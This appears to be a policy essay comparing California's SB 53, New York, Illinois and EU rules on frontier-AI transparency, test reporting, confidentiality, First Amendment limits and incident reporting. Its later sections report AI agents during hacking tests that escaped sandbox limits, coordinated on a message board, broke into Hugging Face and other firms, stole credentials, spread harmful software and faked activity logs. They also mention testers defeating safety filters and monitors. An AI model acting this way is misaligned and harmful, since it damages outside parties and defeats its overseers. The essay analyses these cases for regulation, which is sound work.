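A spending test will miss the small biology company. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above that line, but the Commission still depends on someone telling it about the model.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, combines thresholds for compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It doesn't specify whether a company must meet all of them or any one. This matters more than the individual numbers, because requiring all of them would cover only the first developer in the table, while requiring any one would cover all five.

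California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it should favor tests that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first criterion but not the last, because the records are on the developer's servers. The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's statement, which is the strongest reason so far to change the threshold.

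### What frameworks and model reports must contain

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects. The developer must describe how it sets the capability thresholds that signal catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover standards, security, incidents, internal governance, the risks of internal use, and updates to the framework. But the act "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly's analysis, so two companies could set very different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply.

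The required transparency report is less detailed. Beyond basic facts about the model, it contains only large developers' summaries of their risk assessments and other steps taken under the framework. The July 2025 draft would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and what they did about it. The final act requires only the summary, which might not mention that a threshold was exceeded. The draft would have been much more useful to officials trying to learn when dangerous abilities arrive.

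Developers also have some control over when a report is due. They must report again for a "substantially modified" model, and their own frameworks explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would instead require a new system card whenever an existing model gains a substantial new capability. That is a better trigger, because the size of an update doesn't determine whether a model gains new skills, including dangerous ones.

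The other states changed little of this. Kodama and Chen say New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California's, which should make vague promises harder to defend. Illinois mainly adds the annual audit. An auditor needs something definite to check, so audits may lead companies to write more precise frameworks even though the law doesn't specify how to write them.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to explain more of the reasoning behind a release. A signatory's framework must define risk tiers, justify the boundaries between them, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. The model report, which goes to the AI Office, must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen model outputs from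 each relevant test.

These requirements let officials check a developer's forecasts against what happens. Suppose a company estimates in 2026 that its models won't be able to run a cyberattack without human help until 2028, but one of them does so in 2027. The AI Office would then know that the company underestimates how quickly its models improve, and could give its next forecast less weight. SB 53 doesn't require forecasts, so California will have none to check unless developers volunteer them.

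The lists of risks differ too. Both regimes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, while SB 53 adds models that commit serious crimes such as murder or extortion on their own. A company that finds its model is unusually good at manipulating people could therefore report this to the AI Office but not to California.

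### What makes a test result useful

Suppose a company reports that its model broke into a practice network in 15% of attempts. That figure could mean serious danger or almost none, depending on how the company ran the test.

A small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the company tried 20 times and succeeded three times, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even no successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 14%. An attacker can also keep trying, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A report should therefore state how many attempts the company made, and whether its score is the share that succeeded or the chance of succeeding at least once.

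Evaluators also have to work to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may give the model better tools, more time to reason, or additional training on similar tasks. A company that does little of this will get a low score and can honestly report it. The EU Code calls for adequate computing power, staff and engineering resources, as well as access to the model. If a report states the hours and computing power spent, readers can judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little elicitation.

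Tests under ideal conditions can mislead in the other direction. In a passage reposted on Ftrain, Anthropic compared an outside estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's abilities with how people used the model. The evaluator METR estimated that it could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's coding product, 99.9% of the model's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the measures aren't comparable, since METR's figure is human working time and its test had no users interrupting and no real-world consequences. A regulator can use METR's estimate to judge what a model might do, and the usage data to see what people currently let it do.

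A score also needs a human comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the groups estimates how much danger the model adds beyond what people could do without it. But these trials are expensive, and small ones give imprecise results. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. A company could truthfully report "no statistically significant effect" even though a trial this small could easily miss a large effect.

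Finally, officials need to compare results between companies and over time, but tests become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious. If a statute had required MMLU scores in 2020, officials would now be collecting useless results.

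A regulator could instead keep a list of tests outside the statute and require companies to run both the old and new versions of a test for one generation of models before dropping the old one. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it doesn't depend on any one test remaining useful. Such an index tracks overall progress well but is poor at detecting a particular danger, because a large gain in virology may barely change an average that also covers subjects like arithmetic.

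Most of these details would fit on a standard form. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM, initially for chemical and biological tests. Developers would use it to report what a test measures, how they ran it, how well people do on it, and how the results affected their decisions. Companies could still use different tests, but readers could see when two scores shouldn't be compared, which the state laws currently don't ensure. Publishing details about dangerous tests carries risks, so some of the answers would have to go only to officials.

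### Models that companies use internally

According to 机器之心, by August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that predicted text almost as well as Fable 5.2, which was still its strongest public model in December. By November, Anthropic had a much stronger model, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the company was using it internally.

SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and the EU Code requires model reports to describe how models help to develop or oversee other models. Neither specifies which facts to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap with a list of questions grouped under capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

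Other researchers count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it, but Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, producing training data or running safety tests, whether or not customers can use it. This is an improvement because a public coding model that edits its successor's training code could introduce the same flaw as an internal-only one, and a company shouldn't be able to end its reporting duty by putting the model on sale.

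Their most useful questions concern how much people supervise the work. They ask whether models run for seconds, hours or days without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They also ask how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models, since a sudden increase could show that AI is taking over more of the research. Other questions cover whether anyone has tried to get a model past its monitors, what the company forbids its models to do, and who can use them.

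Officials would need the total number of changes a company makes as well as the share that people review, because the share alone can mislead. Suppose people review 80% of the 1,000 changes a company makes each month, leaving 200 unreviewed. A year later, with AI doing most of the work, the company makes 10,000 changes a month and people review 95% of them. The reviewed share has risen, but so has the number of unreviewed changes, to 500.

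Companies object that such details could reveal research plans to competitors or help a misaligned model evade its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish general summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also worry that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal research could make rivals speed up. To limit the work, they suggest reporting scores on tests of AI research ability after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on the recommended tests, so the scores may soon be uninformative. The questions about supervision should stay useful longer, because they cover the company's practices and have no maximum score.

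California may go further. A state review in November 2026 recommended more openness about automated AI research, along with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing during training would cover models for which a report at release comes too late.

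### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 the leading laboratories began to discuss a single measure they could all publish. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. He published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

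To calculate perplexity, a developer runs the model on text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gives to each correct next token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model that gives each correct token a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.69, and one that gives each a 25% chance has an average loss of 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. These two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, as though they were choosing among two or four equally likely tokens.

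Beyond disclosure, Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI repeated the call for agreed limits on 30 November, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The measure is attractive because it summarizes broad ability in one number, stays useful longer than ordinary tests, and is available before reinforcement learning begins, which could give officials an early warning.

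On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, where it stayed through three versions of Claude Sonnet. It then fell much faster, reaching 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for the strongest internal model in November. The table lists some of the two companies' losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

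| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Readers can't compare the two companies' losses directly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens. For example, two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 200, but the average loss per token would be 0.8 for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 for one that splits it into 200. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this problem,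 but the companies would still need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points. A limit at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

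He also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. For instance, they could change the last stage of pretraining or use a different training objective, and the finished model might be just as good. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so the company would lose almost no business. But to make a model look worse on a broad capability index, a company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

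Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He supports this with audit scores for misaligned behavior in four recent Claude models. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. He also accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

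These objections are much stronger against a limit than against a reporting duty. A company that must stop training at a certain loss has a strong reason to manipulate the number, while one that only has to publish its loss has little reason to do so. Loss would also make a poor coverage threshold for California, because before training a developer can only forecast it, and outsiders can't check it without access to the model. But if regular reports had included loss, officials would have seen in 2026 that Anthropic's pretraining had sped up sharply.

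Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Large developers could include all of these in the quarterly summaries they already send to California. The act doesn't require any of them, and the figures would be hard to compare unless the companies agreed on how to measure them.

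## Choosing who sees the information

Under SB 53, developers put their safety frameworks on public websites but send their summaries of internal risk to a single state office. For every item a legislature asks developers to report, it has to choose whether to make the item public or send it only to officials. Publishing an item can help competitors and attackers as well as voters. If only officials see it, though, nobody else can tell whether they understood it or acted on it.

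### What each audience can do

A law can't publish a document for customers, journalists, academics and rival companies without also making it available to people who want to misuse a model. But publication is the best way to catch errors that take unusual knowledge to notice, because any expert can read the document. It also leaves a lasting record. The test results that Biden's executive order required went only to the Commerce Department, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), so outsiders had no earlier reports to study once the order ended.

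A regulator can use information that would be dangerous to publish. It can act on a weakness before attackers learn of it, and compare several companies' secrets without passing them on. But it may have few staff who can evaluate technical claims.

Vetted evaluators are outside experts who test unreleased models or read confidential material under a duty of secrecy. Charnock and colleagues describe a staff member of the evaluator METR who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their defenses. Publishing the same details before the repairs would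 have helped attackers.

The Assembly committee's paper quotes three advantages of outside evaluation from a draft of the California Report: thousands of people are willing to do it, they have more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. Vetting weakens all three. Perhaps a dozen people get access instead of thousands, the company may choose them, and a secrecy agreement may stop them from saying what they found. Vetted access is therefore a poor substitute for publication when the information is safe to publish.

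### Sorting the items

The table shows one reasonable way to divide the main items. Each audience also receives everything in the columns to its left.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Vetted evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nearly the whole text | The whole text | Nothing further |
| Test scores | Scores, number of attempts, tools and time allowed | Full records of the test | The questions, and access to rerun the test |
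| Biological-weapons evaluation | Conclusion, size of the trial, comparison group | Detailed results | Questions and model answers, for a few specialists |
| Security measures | The standard the company claims to meet | Known weaknesses and deadlines for fixing them | Permission to try to break in |
| Internal use | Kinds of task and general level of supervision | Share of computing power, and which training systems the models can change | Access to test the monitoring |

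A framework should be public because it is a set of promises, and outsiders can't tell that a promise has been broken if they have never read it. Test scores should also be public, with enough detail to compare them. Test questions should not be published, because later models may train on them.

A developer can usually publish the conclusion of a biological-weapons evaluation and the number of participants safely, but not the model's best answers. An answer that corrects a novice's mistake in growing a virus would also correct an attacker's. Even the regulator may be better off without a copy, since someone could steal it from an emergency-management office. A few biosecurity specialists could instead read the answers at the developer's offices and report their judgment.

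The hardest decision is who should see information about how companies use their models internally. Companies fear exposing their research methods, but they already publish some of this information when it suits them. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic published an estimate that its Mythos Preview model made its staff four times as productive on average. A company that publicizes such a figure has little basis for claiming that a general description of how it supervises the model is a secret.

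Some information is sensitive only for a while. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators immediately which internal models share a family with public ones, and telling the public after a short delay. This approach would suit many facts about unreleased models, because a competitor gains much less from learning about a training run after the model is on sale.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

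A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A method for cleaning training data could easily qualify, but a bad safety score usually wouldn't, since a rival can't build anything with it. The company may still lose customers over the score, but that is one of the ways disclosure is supposed to work. Charnock and colleagues accept that no form of summary can fully protect a company whose practices would worry a regulator, and point out that finding such practices early is in the company's interest.

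Elon Musk's xAI tested the trade-secret argument in court by suing over AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes a filing in which xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. The judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had described its secrets too generally to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that supports the law.

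Security is a stronger reason for withholding details, but it rarely justifies withholding a whole subject. A developer can disclose that it limits access to model weights and that outsiders have tested its defenses, while keeping the plan of its network private. Readers also need to know roughly how often its filters against misuse fail, but the developer can withhold the exact wording that defeats them, since only an attacker needs it.

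### How California and the EU divide the information

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The text in AGORA requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

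If that explanation is only "redacted for security," readers learn almost nothing. The company might do better to say that it removed two pages on how it detects stolen weights, and that the omission doesn't affect its conclusion about risk. Readers would then know what is missing, and the company could face a penalty if its statement were false, because the act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

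SB 53 has no procedure for officials to see redacted information. Under the vetoed SB 1047, the attorney general could have requested unredacted records, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to rely on the state's general investigative powers, which are better suited to a suspected violation than to routine review. The five-year retention rule is much less useful if nobody reads the records.

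SB 53 also exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk, and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from the state. Without the exemption, a competitor could ask the state for another company's summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit the internal-risk summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

In the EU, the regulator may see much more than the public. Companies that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office their complete frameworks, along with model reports that omit only what national security law requires them to withhold. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the companies' safeguards. The AI Act also requires officials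 to protect trade secrets, but it does require nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Californians can therefore read most of a company's framework, but their state government may not have a fuller copy than the public does. In Europe, the AI Office has the full copy and the public may see only a summary. If a company operates in both places, European officials could check whether the redactions in its Californian version hide anything important, but confidentiality rules would probably prevent them from telling Californian officials.

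### What the public loses

Suppose a developer's quarterly summaries show that its models are doing more and more of its research with less and less supervision, and the state does nothing. There may be a good reason, or the office may not have understood the summaries. Voters who can't see the summaries can't tell which, or even whether the summaries reported anything worrying.

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have made risk assessments for internally used models public. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments replaced them with confidential summaries. The change protected legitimate secrets, but the act has few safeguards to make up for the loss of public disclosure. The state must publish yearly aggregate reports on incidents and on whistleblower complaints, and it may pass the underlying reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Neither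 provision mentions the internal-risk summaries, so the legislators who would have to write a safety rule for internal use may never see the best evidence for one.

A yearly aggregate would fix part of this by showing the trend without naming any company. The office could report, for instance, that four of six large developers now let models work for days without human direction, up from one the year before. With so few companies, though, readers could often guess which one a detail described, so the office would have to keep the summary general or delay it.

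Outside evaluators can help by publishing their own conclusions and saying how much the public version leaves out. METR did this in November 2026, disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers still had to take that evidence on trust, but they knew how much of it they couldn't check.

### The constitutional limit on required speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it also protects companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts review disclosure laws under one of three tests, and that the choice of test often decides the case.

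Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few laws pass. Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), these laws must directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary.

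The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that such ads mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive.

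Courts have since made it harder to qualify under *Zauderer*. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required certain anti-abortion pregnancy centers to post notices about state services, including abortion. The notices were factual, but the Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech, racism, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The judges decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. They objected to making companies take positions on politically charged subjects in the state's terms, but suggested that a state could still require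 companies to publish their existing policies.

Another case from the same year is closer to SB 53. California had required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children and describe how they would reduce those risks. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement too, because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. Businesses had to give the assessments only to the attorney general, on request, but the judges held that the First Amendment still applied. Confidential reporting therefore protects a company's secrets without removing the constitutional problem.

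Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Later panels struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

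### xAI's challenge

xAI's case against AB 2013 is an early test of how these precedents apply to AI. The company, now called SpaceXAI, filed it on 29 December 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. On the First Amendment, xAI argued that the law compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint, because its real purpose was to root out certain biases in training data.

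On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that the talk of bias came from a supporter's testimony, not from the statute or any legislator. He also decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or another one. But he applied the intermediate test instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

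xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime.

The suit doesn't challenge SB 53, but a broad ruling could affect it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want the most lenient test. If the court applied strict scrutiny, developers would have a strong basis for challenging the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win, but he worries that repeated requests for injunctions could switch disclosure laws off and on unpredictably. That would leave gaps in the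 evidence even if the states eventually won every case.

Some free-speech advocates support disclosure requirements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to make companies disclose accurate, useful information about commercial products. On this view, disclosure serves the First Amendment by giving people more information to think about and use in argument. A company can reply that the same reasoning would let a state make companies say almost anything a customer might find useful.

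### Which duties are safest

The safest disclosures to require are plain facts about a product that people can buy, such as a model's release date, its languages and restrictions on its use. SB 53 requires all three. The number of attempts in a test, the tools the model had and whether outsiders took part should be nearly as safe to require. Disclosing these facts might embarrass a company, but it doesn't make the company take a side.

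A requirement to publish a safety framework is fairly safe from legal challenge where a company already has one, given what the Ninth Circuit wrote about existing policies. A challenger could object that SB 53 goes further, because it makes large developers write a framework covering ten subjects the state chose. California could answer that the leading companies had adopted frameworks voluntarily, and that the act lets each company decide what its framework says.

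Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to challenge. A developer could argue that whether AI might cause a catastrophe is contested, that California wrote the definition, and that the act makes companies give an opinion on the question, much as the children's law did. It could add that testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon means judging the content of speech. The state could reply that these are safety tests of a product and that the company reports its own findings, including any finding that there is no serious risk, whereas the cancer warnings that courts struck down made businesses repeat the government's conclusion. The state has the better argument on that last point, but it isn't certain to win.

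The confidential summaries of internal risk may be the hardest to defend as commercial speech. Judge Bernal's reasoning depended on customers using the information to compare products, but customers won't see these summaries, and some may concern models that aren't for sale. California would have to rely on public safety instead, possibly under a stricter test. Confidentiality would then help the state because it reduces the burden on the company.

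Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie those facts to a product where possible, and avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue. They also note that judges seem more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works, though this isn't a formal rule. This is a problem for safety laws because their most important reports will sometimes make a product look harmful.

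Careful drafting can reduce the problem. A state could ask for the test score, the company's own danger threshold and the model's release date, without asking whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Anyone could then see whether a company had released a model that scored above its threshold. But the state would not get the company's explanation, which the EU can demand and which officials may need most.

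## Setting up incident reporting

Incident reports describe what a model has done, including things nobody at the company thought to test for, while safety frameworks and model reports mostly describe what a developer expects its models to do. In 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computer systems during security tests. Both developers disclosed the break-ins, but American law may not have required either to do so.

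### What incidents reveal that tests miss

A test covers only situations that its designers imagined. Anthropic audits its Claude models for misbehavior before release, but it acknowledged in September 2026 that these audits had given no warning of the recklessness behind the models' four break-ins. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved using the permitted targets. It built one after the incidents. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

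The new exercise can't fully replace evidence from real incidents. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

Incidents also expose mistakes by people and organizations, which no test of a model can measure. OpenAI already had software that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on the tests in which its models escaped. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

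### What the state laws count

Three of SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm to have already occurred. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

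The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Both states allow developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Levi and colleagues, that period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Neither law was in force during the 2026 break-ins.

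### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using very hard exercises. For the tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It meant to keep the agents (copies of a model that act on their own) off the internet and apart from one another, but agents running an unreleased research model got around both restrictions. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the exercises, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, also took part. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

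Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. But in late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs.

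Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found in 141,006 test runs. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had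 broken into outside systems. These four don't include an incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI's incident caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it could only fall under SB 53's deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the incident met all of that category's conditions. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest to show, and the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

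Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Sixteen days later, outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is much better evidence of deception than Snow had at the hearing. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" that showed a possibility of losing control of AI. The case for a duty to report is stronger than Snow's answer suggests, though a court could still find that the incident didn't demonstrate enough added risk of catastrophe.

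KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason: SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests meant to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

Anthropic's four incidents fit SB 53 less well. They caused no reported injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. It is also unclear whether all four models exceeded the act's threshold of 10^26 operations.

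Other American laws leave a similar gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. A break-in at someone else's company may not be material. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, which could apply to the data that Opus 4.7 reached. But a company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no such data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

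The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists four kinds of harm that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so data theft might not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, which LawAI thinks can include attacks by the model as well as on it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission enforces the rules.

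The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. This limit matters less for OpenAI's incident, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a research model, and a report that left out the research model would hardly have been complete. OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office, but not one in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

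| Incident | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Arguable, as deception; a state official decided otherwise | Probably reportable, and OpenAI reported it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probably not reportable | Arguable, as a cyberattack by a model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably not reportable | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably not reportable | Less certain, since Anthropic was still developing the model |
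| Anthropic's research model | Probably not reportable | Weakest case, since the model was unreleased |

### Choosing what counts

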